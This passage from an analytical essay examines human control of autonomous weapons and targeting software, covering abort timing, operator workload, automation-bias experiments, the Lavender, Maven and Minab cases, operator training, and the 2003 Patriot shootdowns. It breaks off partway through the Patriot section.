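Once a munition is in the air, the operator is usually the last person who can correct a mistake in the commander's order. Trabucco gives operators the jobs of guiding the weapon, observing it and terminating attacks that go wrong. In Just Security, she explains that guiding means authorising adjustments that keep the weapon within the law and the commander's intent. For example, an operator might move its search area off a road that has filled with refugees.

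To supervise a weapon while it is operating, an operator needs time, information, attention and a working means to intervene. If any one of these is missing, supervision is useless. An operator who sees a problem but has no radio link can't intervene, and one who has a working link but is looking at another screen won't notice the problem. Sharkey's ideal level of control includes most of these four requirements, and he also wants the operator to be able to react to anything that has changed since the attack was planned, including whether the target is still lawful.

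### How long an operator has to stop an attack

Take a loitering munition that starts its dive 1,500 metres from a vehicle and flies at 50 metres per second. It alerts the operator as the dive begins, so it will hit 30 seconds after the alert. The operator can't spend all of that time thinking. The figures here are invented, but any weapon that people can call off involves similar steps:

| Step | Seconds it takes | Seconds since the alert |
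|---|---|---|
| The alert and picture reach the screen | 1 | 1 |
| The operator notices and turns to them | 4 | 5 |
| The operator judges whether to abort | 18 | 23 |
| The operator presses and confirms "abort" | 2 | 25 |
| The command reaches the munition | 1 | 26 |
| The munition turns away | 4 | 30 |

The last moment to decide is therefore 23 seconds after the alert. An operator who recognises the bus one second later is too late, although the munition is still 300 metres away. In general:

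time to judge = (distance at the alert ÷ speed) − time for all the other steps

The other steps take 12 seconds in this example. If the munition dives at 100 metres per second, it hits after 15 seconds, so the operator has only 3 seconds to judge. Doubling the speed from 50 metres per second cuts the time to judge from 18 seconds to 3, because the other steps still take 12 seconds.

In eighteen seconds, an operator can see that a vehicle is a bus, but probably can't find out who is in an unmarked truck. The simplest way to give the operator more time is to send the alert earlier. If the munition has to circle for 30 seconds after the alert before it dives, the operator has 48 seconds to judge, though some targets will drive away.

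Cruise missiles can fly long enough for operators to redirect them in flight. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* (Cummings and Guerlain) describes a prototype display for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles. The display showed the time left to decide beside each missile that could reach a new target. These times ranged from under two minutes to more than 15 minutes.

States have not agreed how much time operators must have to intervene. In April 2026 the chair of the CCW expert group proposed that people must be able to deactivate autonomous weapons "in a timely manner", according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. The article supports direct human control throughout and lists stricter proposals than the chair's, such as being able to intervene "at any point in time". The diving munition could not meet that standard, because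 no new decision can stop it in the last seven seconds. It would be more practical to require states to calculate the last moment for an abort and show in tests that operators usually decide before it.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

An operator who supervises several munitions may still be dealing with one alert when another arrives. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to judge an alert. With the time for noticing it and pressing the button, each alert occupies the operator for 16 seconds, and a new one can wait at most 8 seconds before it is too late to abort. If each munition sends an alert about once every ten minutes, at random, and the operator skips alerts that are already too old, the results are roughly these:

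| Munitions | Average time between alerts | Alerts the operator reaches too late |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 minutes | 5% |
| 10 | 1 minute | 12% |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 23% |

With 20 munitions, nearly one alert in four gets no useful answer, even though the operator is busy only about 40% of the time. A planner who looked only at average workload would therefore overestimate the operator's capacity. Real alerts also tend to come in bursts. If a convoy drives into the area and four munitions send alerts at once, the operator can deal with only one, and the weapons' default rule (consent or veto) determines whether they attack the other three vehicles.

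The number of weapons one person can supervise depends on how fast the weapons move and how often they need a decision. Someone might manage dozens of slow missiles that rarely need one, but not two fast munitions over a busy road. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 Tomahawks in a single strike. Cummings and Guerlain thought that searching through all of them for missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead would overwhelm a controller, so they gave that search to the computer and left the choice among the remaining missiles to a person.

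Giving each operator fewer weapons reduces overload but can make boredom worse. With a single munition, the operator waits ten minutes for each alert, and nearly every alert may be correct. People who watch for rare events over long periods tend to lose vigilance, so they notice the events more slowly or miss them. In the time budget above, noticing the alert took 4 seconds. If a bored operator takes 15 seconds, only 7 remain for judging it.

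Armed forces can shorten operators' watches and keep a second operator ready for bursts of activity. But both measures require more people, and reducing staff is one of the main reasons for using autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) distinguishes short, narrow engagements, where supervision may work well, from long campaigns with many targets, where it can gradually become nominal.

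### Experiments on automation bias

Even an attentive operator with enough time may accept a wrong recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain tested this soon after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, using paper versions of the Tomahawk display. After an hour and a half of training, 64 engineering students each chose which missile to redirect to a newly discovered target, once with a plain table and once with icons that ranked the computer's three best candidates. Half of the students had intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account, which made its advice wrong.

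The students decided significantly faster with the icons, but not significantly more accurately. With the icons, they also made more mistakes when the advice was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain took this as a sign of automation bias and left recommendations out of the next prototype.

The result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because students who got wrong advice also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, which may have made their task harder. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect. The students were also matching missiles to a target, not deciding whether anyone should attack it. The paper cites a 2001 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft that made a more useful comparison, because it included pilots who got no advice. Pilots with correct advice did better than that group, and pilots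 with wrong advice did worse.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, came closer to the decision to attack. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, after which they could change their answer and had to decide whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong. In fact it disagreed with them at random, half of the time. The researchers ran the experiment in a laboratory and then online:

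| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed, the online participants did worse than chance. Making the robot more humanlike made little difference. People changed their answer in 68% of cases when it had a face and gestures, and in 65% when it was a plain machine that displayed text. They were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which is slightly reassuring.

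The online participants rated the robot as better than themselves at a hard memory task. If they had been right, changing their answers would often have been sensible. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence. They never learned which answers were correct, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was useless. Operators in combat may not find out for days whether they hit the right target, if they ever do. But Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real targeting and that they did not test soldiers.

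Experiments since then, including the 2026 study of West Point cadets by Kahn and colleagues, give some reason to expect more caution from military users. None of the cadets who had a robot adviser in the 2025 study by Tossell and colleagues described following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet about half of them still changed their answer. Saying that they distrust a machine is evidently not enough to make people independent of it. (Whether training can do that is a separate matter.)

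Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only if they ask for it. Such measures reduced overtrust in an earlier study about planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still deferred to it. They had no further evidence to look at. Deliberating first would probably help more if an operator who disagreed with the software could zoom in on the vehicle or ask for a second drone to look at it.

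### Reviewing a thousand proposed targets

Software that proposes targets for people to approve creates a similar problem on a larger scale. Suppose it proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Hurried reviewers spend 20 seconds on each and catch 10% of the errors, while careful reviewers spend 10 minutes and catch 60%. If neither group rejects any correct targets:

| | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each |
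|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |
| Errors caught | 10 | 60 |
| Errors approved | 90 | 40 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 9.1% | 4.3% |

The careful review takes 161 hours longer and catches 50 more errors, or about one for every three hours of extra work. The extra time seems worthwhile if each error could kill a family. But 40 wrong targets still get through, so human review cannot make up for software that is wrong this often.

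The catch rates are invented, and more time may not always raise them. A reviewer who spends ten minutes rereading the data that misled the software may learn nothing new, and two minutes with a recent photograph might be more useful. A unit could measure its own catch rate by secretly adding known errors to the list, provided it removes, before any attack, the ones reviewers miss.

### Lavender

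In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation into software of that name. Drawing on accounts from six intelligence officers, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used the software to mark people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. The officers said that the number of people marked had reached 37,000 at its peak.

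Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. According to the officers, it proposed people as targets, and humans decided whether to bomb them. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University website, also classifies it as a decision-support system. The case is relevant to autonomous weapons because it concerns how much control human approval provides.

The most serious allegations come from an extract in Longreads (2024), which reports that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

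Fortune (2024) reported officers' claims that Lavender was about 90% accurate, but had not verified them. If that figure applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. Checking a target's sex would catch few of these errors. If 10 of every 100 people wrongly marked were women, the check would catch those 10 and miss the 90 men, as the hurried reviewers did in the example above.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, which 40 analysts could complete in roughly four weeks. This suggests that the army had time for much longer reviews, and that the short ones, if they happened as described, were largely a choice. Even ten minutes may be far too short to establish whether someone belongs to an armed group.

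The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it was a list of people the army could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each one.

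The army may have required independent checks that some officers skipped under pressure, which would explain part of the disagreement. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the accounts partly overlap, and that the important question is whether analysts properly vetted the names the software produced. But the two sides also contradict each other on what the software does, which skipped checks would not explain. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. The officers' testimony is detailed and deserves to be taken seriously, but it is anonymous and mainly describes the early part of the war.

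### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used decision-support software on a large scale when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System, built on the earlier Project Maven, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how image-recognition software can draw a yellow box around a possible target. A user can then select the target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Analysts remain responsible for checking the software's labels.

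Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI had reduced some work from hours or days to seconds. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran during Operation Epic Fury*).

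Humans could decide on every target at this pace. The average was about 340 targets a day, and seven people working eight-hour shifts could give each target ten minutes. The 1,000 targets of the first day would take 21 people, and planners could have reviewed many of those targets before the war. But armed forces also use the software to work with fewer staff. CSIS cites an assessment that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If all 20 only reviewed targets for an eight-hour shift, they would have 160 hours, slightly less than they would need to spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets.

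Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the software had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Language models may increase the pressure on reviewers. CSIS quotes an unnamed official who credited these models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Unless commanders add reviewers or approve only part of what the software proposes, each target will get less attention.

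The public accuracy figures are old, but they make it doubtful that the software's proposals are good enough for quick approval. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS says that the system has improved dramatically since its early exercises, but gives no newer accuracy figure. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of military AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the AI was introduced, though that alone does not show that the software caused the increase.

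### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media put the number at 182, most of them children. By early July, the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its investigation's findings (Associated Press, 2026). Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

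These accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base, and American maps did not show the change. According to a CNN report on the website of television station KEYT, an official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school in Minab. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI or other software was to blame, and that Claude, the Anthropic language model supplied for Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Officials told the newspaper that human error was the more likely cause. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, says Bloomberg reported in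 September that people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats that claim but notes that AI's role remains unresolved while the inquiry is unpublished.

Before the strike on the school in Minab, an analyst had recorded that the site was a school, but the people preparing the strike missed the note, according to The Decoder. Three sources also told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, but that they ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If this is right, the necessary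 information was available in time, but people did not pay attention to it. Being able to redirect a Tomahawk in flight would not have helped, because nobody watching the missile had a reason to think that its target was wrong.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. This is sensible because a public map might show a school that a military database does not. But users reportedly ignored an earlier set of warnings, so a flag would protect a school more reliably if the platform blocked the strike until a named person had looked at a recent image and recorded why the attack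 could go ahead.

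## Training operators and commanders

Users reportedly ignored warnings that appeared on screen before the Minab strike, so a better display might not have helped. Training is meant to change how people respond to such warnings.

### What each person has to learn

The operator of a munition that searches for enemy trucks has to know what triggers a match, what the boundary prevents, and what the munition does if nobody answers its request. Puscas adds that operators must learn where a system is weakest, but one expert told her that engineers tend to highlight where their system works best and find it difficult to be open about its weaknesses.

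Operators also have to recognise a typical failure when it appears. An operator who has read that a bus with a hot engine can match the target profile may still approve an attack on one at dusk.

Training should also produce *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a system only as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. The munition makes many more false matches in snow than on open farmland, so an operator who trusts it equally in both is badly calibrated in at least one of them.

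Operators also need to practise refusing and aborting attacks, including in front of a commander who wants to go ahead. They need enough legal judgement to notice when a lawful attack becomes unlawful, for example because the soldiers beside a truck have put their hands up.

Commanders and legal advisers need different knowledge:

| | Has to know | Has to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | What triggers a match, which failures are common, and the last moment for an abort | Checking, refusing and aborting under time pressure |
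| Commander | Error rates in the planned conditions, what the tests left out, and what the weapon does without a link | Setting limits, and deciding not to use the weapon |
| Legal adviser | How test results translate into expected civilian harm, and which changes need a new review | Questioning the staff's figures before the commander signs the order |

If a launch near a town is delayed from night to morning, the commander has to realise that the traffic estimate behind the order no longer holds, but doesn't need to be able to tell a bus from a truck on a thermal image. A legal adviser given only an accuracy figure has to ask how many civilian trucks use the road.

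### From the classroom to the unit

Classroom instruction is the cheapest method and works well for teaching facts, such as test results and the reasons for each limit, but less well for habits. Puscas warns of *habit transfer*, in which people who get a new interface keep operating it like the old one. Trainers therefore have to point out the differences, especially if the same button now does something else.

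Trainees can experience the system's failures in a simulator without hurting anyone. It seems sensible to teach the manual task first, because operators who have learned to judge vehicles without help can compare the software's answer with their own. Operators who have always worked with the software may only learn to accept its answers.

Unit exercises test whether people work together properly. Organizers could delay a launch by five hours and see whether anyone redoes the traffic estimate. They could also jam the radio link, then ask the operator and the commander separately what the munition will do next. If their answers differ, more simulator practice for the operator alone won't solve the problem.

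A certificate should show that someone has passed a realistic test, but a short test is weak evidence of skill. The formula used to limit a weapon's likely failure rate after a run of tests without failures also applies to people. If a trainee catches all 10 planted errors in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on their true miss rate is 26%. If they catch all 40 in a longer test, the limit falls to about 7%.

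### A simulator exercise with planted errors

Suppose trainees supervise a simulated munition that requests approval for 200 attacks over several sessions. The instructors have made 40 of the requests wrong, and the trainees know that about one in five will be wrong. They can look at the video, zoom in, or ask for a second picture before approving or refusing each request.

Each decision has one of four outcomes, much like those that Kahn and colleagues used to classify answers in their study of West Point cadets. The trainee can approve a right request, refuse a wrong one, approve a wrong one (a missed error) or refuse a right one (a needless refusal). Three invented trainees, and a fourth who presses "approve" every time, might score as follows:

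| Trainee | Missed errors (of 40) | Needless refusals (of 160) | Correct decisions | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 40 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Trusting | 24 | 4 | 86% | 0.38 |
| Suspicious | 2 | 64 | 67% | 0.55 |
| Careful | 6 | 16 | 89% | 0.75 |

The last column comes from a simple formula:

discrimination score = share of wrong requests refused − share of right requests refused

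The careful trainee refuses 85% of the wrong requests and 10% of the right ones, for a score of 0.75 (0.85 minus 0.10). Anyone who approves everything, refuses everything or tosses a coin scores about zero. The percentage of correct decisions is a poorer guide. By that measure, the trusting trainee comes just behind the careful one despite missing four times as many errors, and the suspicious trainee ranks below someone who approves every request without looking at the screen.

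The discrimination score still isn't enough to decide who should get the job, because one kind of mistake can do much more harm than the other. The careful trainee does the least harm if a missed error is 10 times as bad as a needless refusal, and the suspicious trainee does if it is 20 times as bad, with the two equal at 12 times. A commander might reasonably prefer the suspicious trainee near a town, but that trainee's 64 needless refusals could be fatal on a ship under missile attack.

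Instructors should count a correct refusal as a missed error if it comes too late to call off the munition. They should also tell trainees the right answer soon after each decision. Participants in the experiment by Holbrook and colleagues never got this feedback.

A simulator exercise in which one request in five is wrong gives instructors enough errors to score, but it can teach trainees to be too suspicious. Suppose a careful trainee catches 85% of wrong requests and refuses 10% of right ones, and does the same in combat, where only 2% of requests are wrong. Out of 1,000 requests, the trainee would catch 17 of the 20 wrong ones but also refuse 98 right ones, so about 85% of the refusals would be mistakes. Commanders may then begin overruling the trainee. A second exercise with a realistic error rate would help, provided it lasts long enough for trainees to get bored.

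### What knowing about AI does

General lessons about AI may not make people rely on it more sensibly, at least at first. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received an opinion from an algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

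Horowitz and Kahn found that how often people changed their answer after learning the algorithm's answer varied with their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for people with the most. For familiarity alone, which included having read or heard about AI, the chance rose from 19% to 29% and then fell to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

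If the same pattern holds as one person learns, a half-day course on AI could take a soldier from the low starting point to the peak. But the survey compared different people at one time and did not train anyone. Changing an answer was also sometimes right. And few participants were near the top of the scale, since only 25 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues used the same task with cadets, who had military training and some teaching about AI. In the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for civilians of similar age and education. Those percentages include rounds in which the algorithm was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as AI background and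 skill at the task.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when their adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when testing was still under way. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' behaviour is close to what calibrated trust requires, and it suggests that giving operators test results is worthwhile.

It is less clear that training caused the difference. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause.

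They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, cadets 44.4% of the time and civilians 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. This conclusion looks doubtful because the calculation seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. It uses 516 cadet decisions, about as many as all the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm. The study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so a cadet who was right, heard the algorithm agree and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The exercise above avoids this problem because trainees see the request before they decide anything.

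### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Letting people see a system fail is much more effective than telling them that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked 24 engineering students to look after a spacecraft's simulated air supply. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

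All the students heard during training that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them it worked perfectly throughout the training. For the others, it missed two of ten faults, and the researchers made sure that they found out. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and finally gave one wrong diagnosis:

| | Only warned | Had experienced missed faults |
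|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |

By the second missed fault, the students in the first group had caught up. They had presumably learned the same lesson from the first missed fault, but in combat someone might have died before they did.

The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students experienced wrong diagnoses during training instead. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Operators of a munition would probably have to rehearse false matches, missing alerts and misleading mode displays separately.

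These percentages are rough because the experiment had only 24 students, one of whom the researchers excluded. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives more reason for confidence because it tested 88 students, on a newer version of the simulator. The students first learned to find faults by hand and passed a test before taking part. Half of them then saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before.

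Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, six had not checked all the relevant data. The other five had looked at everything they needed to discover the mistake, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. A training simulator that records only whether someone opened the picture would therefore count such an operator as having checked properly. Reichenbach and colleagues found this by stopping the program straight after the decision and asking the students what they had seen, which instructors could easily do too.

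In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on automation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency, which means checking a system too little, occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. They found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice cannot overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

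This is compatible with the Berlin experiments, although it sounds more pessimistic. Practising with a system that keeps working can teach people to trust it. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had seen no failure trusted the aid more and more over the first three half-hour blocks. Students who had seen it fail made fewer mistakes, but two of them still followed the wrong diagnosis. The longest sessions took about two hours, so they cannot show whether an operator will still be careful six months after practising.

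### Skills that fade and failures that rarely happen

Operators can lose the ability to do a task if the machine always does it for them. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes a manager who lets software sort job applications. The manager reads fewer of them and gradually becomes less sure what a strong candidate looks like. If the software then overlooks a good applicant, the manager may not notice. Similarly, an operator who only confirms the machine's "enemy truck" labels could forget how to recognise an enemy truck.

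Units can reduce this loss by having operators regularly identify vehicles before the software shows its answer. Puscas also suggests introducing autonomous functions gradually, so that people understand the system and learn when and how to return to manual control. Both measures take time that the software was supposed to save. Neither stops people from losing vigilance on long watches, and Puscas notes that careful selection and training don't fully prevent this either.

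Operators can't easily learn about rare failures from experience. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who handles 200 during an exercise has an 18% chance of seeing even one error. Instructors can add more errors, but only of the kinds they already know about. If nobody has discovered that the munition ignores trucks under striped tarpaulins, no simulator will include that fault. Trainees can still learn to take a second look at anything odd, though this is harder to teach and to score than recognising a known fault.

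Better software does not remove the need for this training. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that reported people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### Retraining after a software update

After an update, what operators have learned about a weapon's errors can become harmful. Suppose operators know that a munition often mistakes buses for enemy trucks in snow, so they check every match in snow carefully. An update fixes that fault, but the new version tends to mistake concrete mixers for rocket launchers. Operators who haven't heard about the change will waste time checking correct matches in snow and will approve attacks on concrete mixers in sunshine.

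Retraining after a software update should start with what has changed and let operators see the new version's mistakes for themselves. They can then repeat the scored exercise with the new software. Commanders, who set the limits on where the munition can go, also need the new error rates. A minor change, such as one to the battery display, may need only a short notice.

If weekly updates each require half a day of retraining, operators spend a tenth of a five-day week on it. A force could save time by combining several updates, but its weapons would then stay vulnerable to new decoys for longer. Keeping operators trained is much harder when a weapon continues learning in the field. Puscas explains that the weapon will learn differently there than it did during its own training, so instructors can't show operators in advance how it will behave.

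### The speed of the weapon

Training can make people faster, but only up to a point. In the earlier example of a munition that sends an alert 1,500 metres from its target and dives at 100 metres per second, the operator had 3 seconds to judge whether to abort. Suppose practice halves the time taken to notice the alert, from 4 seconds to 2, and to press and confirm "abort", from 2 seconds to 1. The operator then has 6 seconds to judge instead of 3.

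If the munition dives at 200 metres per second, it hits after 7.5 seconds. Displaying the alert, sending the command and turning the munition away take 6 of those seconds, and training can't shorten these steps. That leaves the operator 1.5 seconds to notice the alert, judge the picture and press the button. At that speed, people have to decide before the dive begins, so training has to concentrate on the mission order.

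### Current programmes

Armed forces publish more about teaching people to use drones and robots than about teaching them to doubt the software. US Army Special Forces graduated their first ten Robotics Technician Integrators on 2 October 2026. *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a 19-week course for warrant officers, who are technical specialists. Students worked on AI skills, wrote code and used drones, ground robots, sensors and electronic warfare equipment. Applicants had to pass interviews, a psychological assessment and a test of basic coding, software and robotics knowledge.

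The graduates will advise commanders at group and brigade level. Michael Updike, who designed the programme, told Lawrence that units from brigade level upwards did not understand well enough how to use robots in operations. An adviser who knows both the technology and the commander's plans could help with decisions before a launch, such as whether the weapon suits the valley and what it will do without a communications link. However, the published description doesn't mention practice in refusing wrong recommendations. Ten people are also too few to advise the whole Army, which plans to expand the programme.

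The course prepares its students for change. One graduate, who now teaches the next group, said that it gives them knowledge "with the understanding that the technology will evolve". The Special Forces' training chief made a similar point, saying that battlefield autonomy requires more than drone pilots and mechanics (Tucker, 2026, *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*).

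The Army is also training soldiers to specialise in small drones. *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that about 30 of them were on a course in Arizona in August 2026. Flying a drone by hand helps prepare soldiers to take over from software, but it differs from supervising a weapon that chooses its own targets.

Puscas cites a 2018 publication by the British defence ministry's doctrine centre on the need to train people who work with AI through simulation in both live and synthetic environments. Live training uses real equipment in the field, while synthetic training uses computer-generated scenes. The two complement each other well because a computer can present hundreds of planted errors in a day, while a field exercise also includes bad weather, tired people and broken radios. This principle for designing courses doesn't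 show what British operators now learn.

The largest planned change is a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The Army is separately setting up its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command under a memo of 1 October (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

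Vincent (2026) obtained a Pentagon memo of 30 November with the timetable for the joint Autonomous Warfare Command (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo set a deadline of 4 December for directing the services on career fields and ratings (job specialities) for robotics. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, although Congress must authorise its creation.

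Vincent quotes a mission to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and adapt their use. None of the published milestones covers what operators must know, how often they must practise aborting an attack, or what score they need to pass. The decision on career fields could still greatly affect training. If supervising autonomous weapons becomes a long-term job, people can build experience of how the systems fail and pass it on. If it remains a temporary duty, the unit will lose much of that experience each time someone moves on.

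## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

In the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The shootdowns involved many of the weaknesses described so far. British and American inquiries examined both cases. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, then spent years studying their causes.

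A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van, where a small crew watches the objects on the radar. In semi-automatic mode, the system needs an operator's consent to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon.

The Patriot batteries' main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the batteries had successfully engaged eight of the nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and probably the ninth. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

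### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning to an air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry, describes the shootdown.

The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a nearby Patriot battery started tracking it. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles, and their screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They checked it with *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a system that sends a signal to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

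Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide. The British Board is probably the better source, because it had American witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. A crew with a minute might have time to radio a neighbouring unit, but in 10 seconds it can do little except accept or reject what the screen shows.

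### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, some units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until somebody returned it to "ready". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

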